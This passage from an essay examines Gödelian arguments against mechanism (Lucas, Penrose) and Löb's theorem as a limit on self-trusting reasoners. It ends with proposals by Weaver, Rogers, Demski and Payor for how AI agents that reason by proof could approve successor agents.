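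Lucas compares the argument to a game. The mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, names any machine he likes, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even if he installs a routine that adds Gödel sentences forever, a finite rule describes the routine, so the machine that includes it has yet another Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had objected that each such victory is a petty triumph over a single machine, and that nobody beats all machines at once. Lucas answers that a model of the mind has to be some particular machine, so he only needs to be able to beat whichever one the mechanist chooses.

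The fourth step depends on the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas thinks he may assume that a machine meant to model him is consistent, because he may assert his own consistency. He argues that people drop contradictions when they notice them, aren't willing to say just anything, and have to take their own consistency for granted to think at all. He accepts that a machine could not prove its own consistency, but says a mind can rely on informal arguments from outside any system.

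Lucas therefore starts from human self-trust, just as the argument from human reasoners does. He infers that people are not machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff infer in a footnote that a machine could have the same trust.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and expanded it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic conclusion is that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". He points out that his critics mostly did not challenge this conclusion and that Gödel would have agreed with it. The second book also contains a stronger argument, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to nine commentators. This argument does not require me to know, or even believe, that I am a particular theory.

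1. Suppose that a theory T captures all the methods of proof available to me.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition T is sound.
3. Let T′ be T with the extra assumption "I am T". On the same supposition, T′ is sound as well.
4. So the Gödel sentence of T′ is true, and T′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am T, and T′ should contain everything I can derive from that supposition.
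6. This is a contradiction, so I am not T.

Penrose also asks where such a theory could have come from. It would have to cover mathematics well beyond ZF, since people can see that ZF's own Gödel sentence is true. Such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival, so he doubts that natural selection produced a procedure that answers them correctly. He thinks it more likely that selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. It is plausible that selection favoured a general ability, but that ability could be computational too. It would not need to contain any set theory in advance, just as it does not contain the rules of chess.

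### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

Lucas's game assumes that he can tell whether the machine in front of him is consistent. Koellner gives an example where nobody can: PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and it can be stated in the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check whether any given number has P. If the conjecture is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so the extended theory is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the theory is consistent. Telling whether the theory is consistent would therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has done.

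An ability to determine, for every theory, whether it is consistent would also settle every conjecture of this form, and no machine can do that. So if Lucas replies that an idealized mathematician would eventually find out whether any given theory is consistent, he is assuming from the start that the mind is not a machine. Supposing that the machine is a copy of Lucas doesn't help him either. Without further assumptions, he can show only that the machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go beyond what the machine can prove, he has to assert outright that it is consistent.

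In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf accused Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. He imagined a machine called Maud. Gödel showed that Maud can't derive its Gödel sentence from its axioms by its rules, but Lucas can't do that either. Lucas may have an informal proof of the sentence, but that is a different achievement, and Gödel did not show that machines can't do the same. Benacerraf also argued that Gödel's theorems yield philosophical conclusions only when combined with philosophical premises. Typically they refute a combination of views and leave open which one to give up. I could give up the view that I am a machine, or I could keep it and accept that I cannot know which machine I am.

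In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, Lucas agreed that the argument needs philosophical premises. He said it was a method for defeating any particular mechanist, and that Benacerraf had distorted it by treating it as a single rigorous proof. He thought the suggestion that we are machines of a kind we cannot know emptied mechanism of all content. That objection seems too quick, because the claim that some program lists everything I could prove is either true or false whether or not I can find the program. Logicians have also worked out quite precisely what the claim allows.

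Koellner sets out the results of William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson in a system with axioms about truth, about provability in formal theories, and about what the idealized mathematician can prove. He deliberately chooses assumptions that favor Lucas. The idealized mathematician can prove every logical truth, draws every logical consequence of what she has proved, proves only truths, and can prove that she has proved whatever she has proved. Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these principles. He also proved that they are consistent with the claim that the idealized mathematician is a machine, so nobody can refute that claim from these principles alone. Carlson later showed that they are also consistent with her knowing that she is a machine. However, she cannot know which machine she is.

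Löb's theorem explains why. Suppose she knows that she can prove exactly what a certain theory T proves. She also knows that whatever she can prove is true, since this is one of the principles. So for every sentence φ she can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ". But T proves whatever she can prove, so T proves its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every sentence, including the false ones, which contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths. If she does not know which theory is hers, she can still say "whatever I can prove is true", but the argument fails because she cannot turn this into a statement about provability in T.

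Penrose's stronger argument doesn't fit into this system because it applies truth and provability to sentences that themselves mention truth and provability, which is how the liar paradox arises. David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), was almost the only commentator to discuss the argument. According to Penrose, Chalmers replied that we cannot know we are sound without contradiction. Penrose answered that no contradiction arises if the belief in our soundness covers only a limited class of statements, such as statements that a given computation never halts. Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* (2003), found that the premises are inconsistent if the notion of truth is unrestricted. The usual restrictions on truth either invalidate the reasoning or bring in further presuppositions.

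The outcome depends on how one resolves the paradoxes, as Gödel expected. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a system without the usual restrictions in which Gödel's disjunction is again provable. *Proving that the mind is not a machine* (2018) presents an argument against mechanism that succeeds if one adopts a particular solution to the paradoxes. A mechanist could adopt a different one. Until there are independent grounds for choosing between the solutions, such a proof won't settle whether people are machines.

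### How ideal is the idealized mathematician?

The logician Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995) that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He listed technical mistakes in Penrose's book, which he did not think damaged its main case, and objected to its picture of mathematics. A machine that generates all proofs in order may eventually find the same theorems as people do, but no mathematician works like that. Mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and experience for which there are no general rules, and a proof can be checked mechanically only once it exists.

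Penrose also assumed that we recognise a theory's consistency by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Feferman pointed out that we can also show that the theory is consistent if a second theory, which we have better reasons to accept, is consistent. In this way we can come to trust theories one at a time, without a general belief in our own soundness.

In his later work, Feferman suggested replacing the Formalist-Mechanist Thesis with a weaker one, in which the rules of mathematics are fixed but open-ended. Induction is the simplest example. PA's induction axioms cover only the properties that its language can express, but a mathematician who accepts induction does not seem to have a particular language in mind, and would apply it to any definite property, including ones that nobody has defined yet. Once she has the concept of a true arithmetical sentence, she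 can apply induction to it and prove, as ZF does, that PA is sound. So accepting the rule commits her to more than PA, but how much more depends on which concepts she later acquires, which the rule doesn't determine. On this view, there may be no fact about everything she would accept.

Shapiro, in *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism* (1998), held that the idealization is too vague to determine a set. It is unclear, for example, exactly what the idealization removes. Koellner reports little agreement on how ideal the idealized mind is supposed to be. He grants the idealization for the sake of argument but ultimately considers it unjustified.

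Whether an idealized mathematician is a machine depends on how much time we imagine she has. We have to imagine that she doesn't die, because any actual person proves only finitely many theorems, as Benacerraf notes, and a program can list any finite set. Koellner's principles already imply that she can prove logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. If every calculation she makes must still end after some finite time, she can check Goldbach's conjecture for any finite number of even numbers, but never for all of them. If she can complete infinitely many calculations, she can settle the conjecture by checking every even number. She can also identify every computation that never halts, and no program can list all of those.

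Removing error from the idealized mathematician is no simpler. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that contained a mistake, and Penrose reasonably replies that mistakes of this kind are correctable. But Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent because of a principle he sincerely accepted. If the idealized mathematician makes no slips but keeps Frege's principles, she can prove everything. If we also remove every false principle, she is sound, but only by definition. She is then entitled to trust herself completely, but this does not show whether Frege was entitled to trust himself or whether we are entitled to trust ourselves.

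An idealized mathematician who never changes her mind would also have to be based on a real one's views at a particular time, because real mathematicians change their minds about which axioms to believe. Penrose took a passage in a 1966 book by the set theorist Paul Cohen as a sign that Cohen was a Platonist, someone who believes that mathematical objects exist independently of us. Feferman points out that Cohen declared himself a formalist at a conference the following year. Gödel wrote in the 1930s that the kind of Platonism that set theory presupposes "cannot satisfy any critical mind", but he later became one of Platonism's best-known defenders.

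If we instead count only the opinions that a reasoner eventually settles on, these may not form a formal theory, even when the reasoner is a machine. For example, a program could run all other programs in parallel, starting with the claim that each one never stops and withdrawing the claim if that program stops. It would revise each claim at most once, and the claims it never withdrew would be exactly the truths of the form "program p never stops". No program can list exactly those truths, whereas the theorems of any formal theory can be listed by a program.

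Lucas had considered a similar machine, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers, which adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He replied that the machine must have rules for choosing the conjectures, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other machine. His reply is correct for what the machine has accepted by a given time, but not necessarily for the opinions that survive in the long run.

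### What an engineer could copy

If Lucas and Penrose are right, people are not computable and the argument from human reasoners loses its third premise. People might still have the trust they seem to have, but that would be no reason to think a machine could have it.

The argument is stronger if people are computable but what they accept is not a formal theory, because it is open-ended or always subject to revision. Then Löb's theorem does not apply to them directly (though similar reasoning also applies to some reasoners that are not formal theories), and a computable agent could have the same kind of trust. But an engineer would learn from this only what not to build. A program that guesses which other programs run forever is easy to write, and the opinions it never revises are all true, but it has no way to determine which of its current opinions those are. A parent that built such an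 offspring could not rely on the offspring's conclusions when the offspring acted on them. To copy people, the engineer would have to know why human revisions are usually improvements, and the open-endedness of mathematics does not explain this.

Suppose some theory does capture what an idealized mathematician would accept. She can then trust her own reasoning without contradiction, but only as long as she cannot identify the theory. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model knows which theory it shares with its offspring, so it does not meet this condition. An engineer might be able to hide an AI's theory from it, but that would rule out naturalistic trust, which depends on understanding how the offspring works.

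A mathematician who was shown a formal theory and told that it described her reasoning could doubt that it did, or doubt that the theory was sound. If she accepted that it was sound, she would believe something the theory does not prove, so it would no longer describe her reasoning. Nobody has ever had to make this choice, so mathematicians' present trust in themselves does not show that they would still trust themselves if they had to make it.

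## The view that a fully self-trusting person would meet the same limit

Löb's theorem can apply in another form to a mathematician who is not a formal theory. Löb's proof uses three facts about provability and one self-referential sentence, and it also works for anything else with those three properties. The logician Raymond Smullyan applied it to belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes his paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), which finds a "complete parallelism" between people who believe statements and mathematical systems that prove them. If the parallel extends to real people, a person who trusted herself completely would face the same limit as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's program.

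### Löb's theorem for beliefs

Write Bφ for "she believes φ at some time". The theorem applies to a reasoner who meets three conditions:

- She believes whatever she can prove in logic and arithmetic.
- She believes the consequences of her beliefs. If she believes φ and believes φ → ψ, she comes to believe ψ. She also knows this about herself, so she believes B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ).
- She believes that she believes what she believes. If φ is one of her beliefs, so is Bφ. She knows this about herself too, so she believes Bφ → BBφ.

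She must also have, for each sentence φ, a sentence that she takes to be equivalent to "if I ever believe this sentence, then φ". Anyone who accepts arithmetic and can treat her own beliefs as a set of sentences coded as numbers can construct one using Gödel's method.

By Löb's theorem for beliefs, if such a reasoner believes Bφ → φ, she will believe φ. Believing Bφ → φ means being sure that she would not be mistaken in believing φ. Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of puzzles that leads up to Gödel's theorems, calls a reasoner "conceited" if she is sure of this for every φ, and "modest" if she is sure of it only for the φ she believes. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner who meets the conditions is always modest, so if she is also conceited, she believes everything.

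### The sulphur baths

Smullyan tells the story of a man with rheumatism who satisfies the three conditions. The man visits an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, because its sulphur baths might cure him. Before he goes, his doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. The man trusts the doctor and takes the baths, but the next day he starts to worry because he has no evidence that he will ever believe in the cure. He tells this to a native, who replies that if the man ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. The reply seems useless at first, since the man knows nothing about the native, but then he reasons as follows.

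1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, that if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
2. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight.
3. So I will believe that the cure will work.
4. If I believe that, the cure will work, as my doctor told me.
5. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
6. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
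7. Now I believe he is a knight, so by line 5 the cure will work.

The man now believes in the cure, although he has learned nothing about the baths. If the doctor was right, this does no harm, because the belief makes itself true.

But the doctor's advice is needed only for line 4, and a conceited man could do without it, since he is already sure that whatever he believes is true. The native could then have mentioned anything in place of the cure. If he had said "if you ever believe I'm a knight, the moon is made of cheese", a conceited man would have come to believe that the moon is made of cheese by the same seven steps. The native isn't needed either, because he only provides a self-referential sentence, and arithmetic can provide that. A conceited reasoner who meets the conditions can therefore come to believe anything, even without the native or the doctor.

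The trouble comes from being sure of one's accuracy, not from being accurate. In another of Smullyan's puzzles, a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Suppose the visitor never believes anything false. If the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so the visitor would come to believe that he is a knight and would be wrong. So the native is a knight. The visitor can't use this argument himself, because it assumes that he never makes mistakes, and he doesn't know this about himself. If he did use it, he would believe that the native is a knight, which would make the native's statement false. He therefore stays undecided about something that an onlooker can prove. A commenter discussing Yudkowsky's 2008 post *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* wrote that Löb's theorem falsifies the premise "I can prove only things which are true". That claim is too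 strong, because the premise may be true of someone who can't prove it.

### Chalmers's reply to Penrose

Penrose derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that he is sound and that he is a certain machine, and he rejected the second. Chalmers replied that the first assumption alone produces a contradiction. He credits Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators, with suggesting the argument, which adapts Löb's.

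In Chalmers's version, believing something means being able to assert it "unassailably", that is, beyond any doubt. He assumes the three conditions and adds that the reasoner is certain her beliefs are consistent. This is a weaker assumption than certainty that they are all true. Gödel's method supplies a sentence G that she can prove equivalent to "I do not believe G". She can then argue:

1. If I believe G, I believe that I do not believe G, since that is what G amounts to.
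2. If I believe G, I also believe that I believe it.
3. So if I believe G, my beliefs are contradictory.
4. My beliefs are not contradictory.
5. So I do not believe G. That is what G amounts to, so G is true.
6. I have just concluded G, so I believe it, and by line 3 my beliefs are contradictory.

The argument applies equally to a mind that no machine could imitate, because it does not involve programs or formal theories. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about the mind, it would not follow that people can be certain of their own soundness. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it unassailably. We might also be unable to rule out our soundness. *Forever Undecided* shows that a consistent reasoner who meets the conditions and is never wrong about what she believes cannot conclude that she is inconsistent, so she can never settle whether she is consistent.

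Chalmers admits one could blame the contradiction on one of the three conditions instead. He thinks they are all straightforward, and he points out that Penrose relies on them too. This is a good answer to Penrose, but it is less decisive about actual people, who may not meet the conditions.

Penrose limits the belief in his soundness to a class of statements such as "this computation never halts", but this defence is not enough by itself. The class includes the false statement that a certain program, which plainly halts at once, never halts. Anyone certain that all her beliefs in the class are true is therefore certain that she will never believe this statement. But she would believe it if her beliefs were contradictory, because she believes whatever follows from them. So she is also certain of line 4, and the contradiction returns. Penrose would also have to limit the reasoning behind the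 beliefs, for example by excluding any argument that uses the belief in his soundness as a premise.

### What a machine can know about itself

Reinhardt and Carlson's idealized mathematician seems to conflict with this, because she is consistent even though she meets the three conditions and knows that whatever she knows is true. She avoids inconsistency because her language lets her put "I know that" in front of any sentence but does not let her treat being known as a property of code numbers. Gödel's method therefore cannot give her a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

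Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis states what such a reasoner might know about being a machine. In symbols it is

K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ),

where K means "I know that" and Wₑ is the set of numbers that program number e lists. For every property φ that she can describe, she knows that some program lists exactly the numbers she knows to have it. This is the claim that Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved in 2000, to be consistent with her knowing that she is accurate. Carlson's proof uses deep theorems about infinite ordinal numbers.

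Swapping K and ∃e gives a much stronger claim, that there is a particular program she knows to be the right one. She can know that some program is right without knowing which one, just as a detective can know that somebody in the house is the thief without knowing who it is. Löb's theorem rules out the stronger claim for anyone who knows she is accurate.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) gives a short proof that shows how her language would stop protecting her from the contradiction. Arithmetic can describe what program e prints, so Gödel's method produces a sentence equivalent to "program e does not print this sentence". For a machine that knows it is program e, this amounts to "I do not know this sentence", and the contradiction follows much as it did for Chalmers's reasoner.

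A machine can know which program it is if it gives up knowing that it is accurate. Alexander (2013) constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each number e, the construction uses the axioms of arithmetic, some basic axioms about knowledge, and the claim "I know exactly what program e prints", but leaves out "everything I know is true". A program can list all the consequences of these axioms. Usually that program will not print the same things as program e, so the claim about e will be wrong. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, for some e the two lists are the same. If a machine knows exactly those consequences, it correctly identifies itself as program e. Everything it knows is true, although it does not know this.

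Ahrenbach considers dropping the axiom that whatever someone knows is true, but warns that false statements could then count as knowledge, which would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. Alexander's machine shows that this consequence is avoidable, because the axiom can remain true of a machine that does not know it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent program would need to know both its own code and that it is accurate. Of these, Carlson's machine knows only that it is accurate, and Alexander's machine knows only its own code.

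A reasoner cannot escape this limit by relying on colleagues. Alexander reports that machines in a group can all know one another's code, and each can know that those ranked below it are accurate, provided the ranking has no infinite descending chain. But machines that know each other's code cannot consistently trust each other. Suppose Ann and Bob are two such machines, and each is certain that the other is accurate. Then Bob is certain, for any statement φ, that if Ann concludes φ, φ is true. Ann can verify from Bob's code that he is certain of this, and because she trusts him, she becomes certain of it too. She now accepts the soundness schema for her own program, so by Löb's theorem she accepts every statement.

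### Which condition people fail

People do not fully meet any of the conditions. There are infinitely many logical truths, and Smullyan concedes that believing them all would require "something like immortality". People also overlook consequences and are sometimes wrong about what they believe. A self-trusting person could still meet the limit despite these shortcomings, because the argument is short. The man at the baths needs seven steps, and a self-trusting reader who has followed them could take them too. She would avoid the limit only if she failed a condition at one of those steps.

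A person would not escape the limit just by failing the third condition, awareness of one's own beliefs. Suppose the native tells a conceited man who knows only elementary logic, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The man reasons that if he ever believed the native was a knight, the native's statement would be false and the native would be a knave. But he thinks he never makes mistakes, so the native would also be a knight. He concludes that he will never believe the native is a knight, which makes the statement true and the native a knight. He now believes that the native is a knight, and also believes that he does not believe it. Smullyan calls such a reasoner "peculiar". His beliefs may still be consistent, because he may not have noticed that he has the first one, but the second is false even without the greater self-awareness that would lead him to a contradiction.

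A clearer difference is that Smullyan's reasoners never give up a belief, whereas people do when their beliefs lead to absurd conclusions. Smullyan counts everything his reasoners ever believe as part of their beliefs. He expects that if he and his readers found themselves proving that the moon is made of cheese, they would start to doubt the rules of the island.

A tourist can sensibly avoid the problem by doubting the native, but Smullyan notes that a mathematical system cannot, because it can prove the self-referential equivalence. A mathematician who accepts arithmetic and is willing to apply it to her own beliefs can't avoid it this way either. She could object that her beliefs are too indefinite to form a set of coded sentences. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for people has to allow self-reference, since people can understand a sentence such as "If I know this sentence is true, then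 1+1=2". But people can understand that sentence without accepting that their beliefs form a definite set, so she can still object. If she doesn't, the obvious belief to give up is that she is always right.

Löb's theorem applies to one statement at a time, so the problem can affect someone who, like almost everyone, doesn't think she is always right. A mathematician might have no opinion about Goldbach's conjecture but say that if she ever comes to believe it, it will be true. If she is certain of this and meets the three conditions, she can argue like the man at the baths and believe the conjecture today, though no mathematician would accept it on such grounds.

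Perhaps she fails one of the conditions because she refuses to draw a conclusion that follows from her beliefs. Then she keeps her self-trust only because she is not fully logical, and an engineer copying it would have to specify which consequences a machine should ignore. Or perhaps she trusts only proofs of the usual kind, which exclude arguments that start from her own reliability, rather than everything she might come to believe. A summary of *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* similarly recommends trusting a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because you think it. With her trust limited this way, she could meet all three conditions without contradiction, just as ZF can prove that PA is sound.

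The second explanation fits mathematical practice better, since no journal would accept a proof with "whatever I conclude is true" as a premise. But this kind of trust would not be enough for the parent program. Its offspring will eventually have to approve an offspring of its own, and will do so partly because it trusts its own reasoning. The parent therefore has to trust conclusions that depend on self-trust, which the mathematician's trust does not cover.

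## The view that people do not act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's program may perform an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Mathematicians do not follow this rule. They use judgement to decide which problem to work on, whose theorems to cite and when to stop checking, and they take more care with kinds of argument that have misled them before. Proof is one of their tools, and the habits that lead them to use it are not themselves a formal theory. On this view, the Löbian obstacle comes from the program's decision rule, and an agent with a different rule could trust itself without contradicting any theorem.

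In an interview, Muehlhauser's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), the mathematician Nik Weaver says that he and his interviewer might well infer that a statement is true from learning that their theory proves it. He thinks problems arise when one tries to build this inference into a formal system.

### Asserting soundness and acting on it

The program's decision rule determines how it acts on what its theory lets it assert. Löb's theorem limits only the theory, so a programmer can still instruct the agent to act the same way when it learns that φ is provable as when it proves φ. The agent would then rely on its theory being sound without asserting that it is.

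Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, bases a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on a distinction of this kind. Formulas mean nothing by themselves, so an agent needs a mapping from its formulas to things in the world, and the truth of its conclusions depends partly on that mapping, which the logic does not control. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions about some positions. David Hume argued that no purely logical argument justifies our expectations about the future, yet people go on reasoning and expect their conclusions to hold. Rogers infers that every agent must believe, outside its logic, that its logic is sound. An agent with this belief will accept another agent's proof in the same logic as readily as its own, and Rogers concludes that the obstacle disappears. The belief is not certain, so the agent should test it against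 experience and change its logic or its mapping when a conclusion turns out to be false.

The comparison with Hume conflates two problems. If the Löbian obstacle were only a form of Hume's problem, it would affect every offspring, yet a parent that reasons in ZF can approve an offspring that reasons in PA. The obstacle also remains when the agent's axioms describe its world perfectly. Rogers also argues that a logic cannot even state its own soundness, because the statement would have to mention the mapping. This is true of a single statement covering every sentence, but the parent only needs instances such as "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G", which T can state without mentioning a mapping. Rogers is more convincing in observing that people act as if their reasoning were sound without having proved it.

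### What the agent does differently

In the comments, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of tiling agents, asked what an agent with Rogers's extra belief would do differently. Rogers answered that its reasoning would not change. Demski couldn't see how the belief helped in that case. If the agent holds the belief but doesn't reason from it, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument applies as before, and the parent still refuses to build the offspring.

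The belief could instead become an axiom. Demski pointed out that if the axiom is "L is sound", where L is the agent's original logic, the enlarged theory is consistent as long as L is sound. But the enlarged theory doesn't prove its own soundness, so the agent can trust others that use L but not one that shares its new axiom. Adding this axiom is therefore one step of the hierarchy that runs out. If the axiom is instead "L together with this axiom is sound", any theory that contains arithmetic becomes inconsistent.

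Rogers then suggested that parent and offspring could both hold the extra belief but accept only proofs in L. Demski thought this restated the obstacle. If the parent may act only on proofs in L, it cannot justify building the offspring, because L does not prove that L is sound, but if the parent may use the extra belief, it can justify building only an offspring with less freedom to reason than it has.

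To locate the disagreement, Demski used "alief" for what an agent acts on, whether or not it would endorse it, and "belief" for what it would endorse if asked. Someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how has something like an alief without the matching belief. According to Rogers, the obstacle depends on the claim that an agent can trust another only if it believes the other's aliefs. Rogers rejected this claim and held that alieving the other's beliefs is enough when those beliefs are sound. On this view, an agent can act on another's conclusions without first proving that the other's reasoning is sound.

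Rogers and Demski also disagreed about what "trust" means. Rogers thought a definition must be faulty if it implies that an agent doesn't trust itself, since such an agent would waste time second-guessing its own actions. Demski took trust to mean willingness to rely on someone for critical tasks, and thought that if agents lacked it, their design was at fault. He later wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. He didn't need to concede this much, because under the original decision rule the parent does not build the offspring, whatever "trust" means.

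Demski did consider one reply legitimate, namely that logic should not be the basis of an agent's decisions. Another system, perhaps one that learns from rewards, could decide when to use logic. He was still puzzled about why that system should succeed where logic fails, and wondered whether agents have to be irrational at some level. These grounds don't require them to be, because an instruction to act on whatever is provable is not a sentence and so cannot contradict anything the agent asserts. It is less clear how much such an instruction can achieve.

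### A licence to act that is weaker than truth

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has established a sentence φ. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and sends a signal when it has proved φ. When the signal arrives, the machine still can't perform the action, because it has learned only that φ is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. In a similar case, the machine has a short proof that φ is provable, but the proof of φ itself is astronomically long.

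If the machine is instructed to treat "φ is provable" as it treats φ, both problems go away, but two others that Weaver describes remain. The machine may prove that φ(n) is provable for every number n, yet be unable to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. Or it may prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half.

The first of these is a failure of coherent quantified belief. PA fails this requirement for the statement of its own consistency, and Weaver shows that every consistent formal theory containing PA fails it too. So no agent whose beliefs form such a theory can meet this requirement, one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four, if it is taken literally.

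Weaver's solution is to give the theory a new predicate. Write Aφ for "φ is assertible", meaning that φ has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The main assumptions are these:

- φ → Aφ. Anyone who has a justification for φ can recognise it as one.
- A(φ → ψ) → (Aφ → Aψ).
- If every instance of a generalization is assertible, so is the generalization.
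- Every axiom of the theory is assertible.

Weaver leaves out Aφ → φ, the converse of the first assumption. It would guarantee that every justification is correct, including those that rely on it. Adding it produces a contradiction for a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first assumption and not assertible by its own meaning, so L is false. Given AL → L, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, so L would also be true. Without the converse, the argument stops at "L is false", and no contradiction follows. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

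The theory can now prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that whatever it proves is assertible. This is □φ → Aφ, where the soundness schema would have □φ → φ. Weaver changes the decision rule so that whenever φ licenses an action, Aφ licenses it too. The machine can then act on its assistant's signal, and the same rule resolves the other three cases. For example, the theory proves that its own consistency is assertible, although it cannot prove that it is consistent. The machine can therefore do anything that a proof of the theory's consistency would have allowed, without asserting that the theory is consistent. Weaver's later paper, *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), combines assertibility with a truth predicate and proves the combination consistent by not assuming that every grammatical sentence is meaningful.

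For single conclusions, the 2013 proposal gives the machine both reflective and naturalistic trust. The machine can act on proofs it has not written out, and it can trust an assistant whose workings it knows. The proposal provides coherent quantified belief only as a basis for action. Tiling is harder, because a parent that lets its offspring act must approve all the offspring's future decisions at once. Suppose the offspring acts only on proofs that its action makes "G is achieved" assertible. The parent can infer only that it is assertible that "G is achieved" is assertible, which is weaker. Each parent must therefore be allowed to act on a weaker conclusion than its offspring, and with any finite number of levels the line of successors again comes to an end.

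Weaver avoids this by numbering the levels with symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... and adding axioms that make each κ one greater than the next. No whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of the axioms, and a proof uses only finitely many, so no contradiction arises. The agents all use the same theory and each can approve the next, which meets the tiling requirement, but their licences correspond to no definite number of levels. Weaver thinks a solution this odd is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. He also mentions the simpler option of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act.

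### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's result keeps the theory as it is and changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), he uses a toy problem from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The aim is to write a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts a wide range of successors, but never starts a chain of successors that leads to one refusing chocolate.

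A program is safe if every program in every chain of successors starting with it says yes to chocolate. The natural design accepts a successor Y when T proves that Y is safe. For the design to accept a copy of itself, T would have to prove that every program T proves safe really is safe. T can prove that a program that refuses chocolate is unsafe, so proving the claim for that program would amount to proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do.

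Payor replaces "safe" with "good", a property defined in terms of itself. A program is good if it says yes to chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. Gödel's method can construct this definition without vicious circularity because the second "good" occurs only inside a claim about what T proves. The new program accepts Y when T proves that Y is good. T can easily prove that this program is itself good, because it says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be good. The program therefore accepts a copy of itself, and that copy accepts the next one. The argument never infers "Y is good" from "T proves that Y is good".

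A commenter worried that the definition might have many solutions, so that a program using one would reject a program using another. He withdrew the objection when he noticed that, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent. The new program also accepts the old design and everything the old design accepts. But it rejects a program that accepts Y on finding a proof that "Y is good" is provable. Approving that program would require an inference in T from a statement's being provably provable to its being provable, which is another instance of the soundness schema.

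The result achieves tiling with a single theory of constant strength. It does not provide coherent quantified belief, because T is still an ordinary formal theory. It provides reflective trust only in that the program accepts itself; as Payor notes, the program still cannot trust its own theory. Naturalistic trust is also limited. The program judges successors by their code, with no special rule for copies, but it can't rely on another machine's report that a proof exists. On his website, Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. He calls the method brittle, says the basic idea is at least 13 years old, and hopes the method works for some reason other than the successor searching for proofs in the same way as its parent.

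The earlier post gives a different solution to the toy problem. A program accepts another program Y when PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than the program itself, where losing means reaching a refusal of chocolate. Any program trivially passes this test against itself. People often reason like this about their own plans, asking whether a change would make things worse rather than whether the result will be safe.

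### The guarantee that proof was meant to give

One objection is that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose a proof-based agent because they wanted a guarantee that would still hold after many rewritings. An agent that relies on soundness without proving it may approve its successors easily but wrongly.

In the toy problem, the first design never accepts an unsafe successor as long as T is consistent. If Y were unsafe, some finite chain of programs would lead from Y to a refusal of chocolate. T could verify that chain by calculation, so it could not also prove that Y is safe. Payor's program needs more than consistency. Suppose T is the consistent but unsound theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. This theory proves that it proves everything, so it counts any program that says yes to chocolate as good, even one that would accept any successor. Weaver warns that the same theory makes 0 = 1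 assertible in his own system. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, his decision rule would then license any action.

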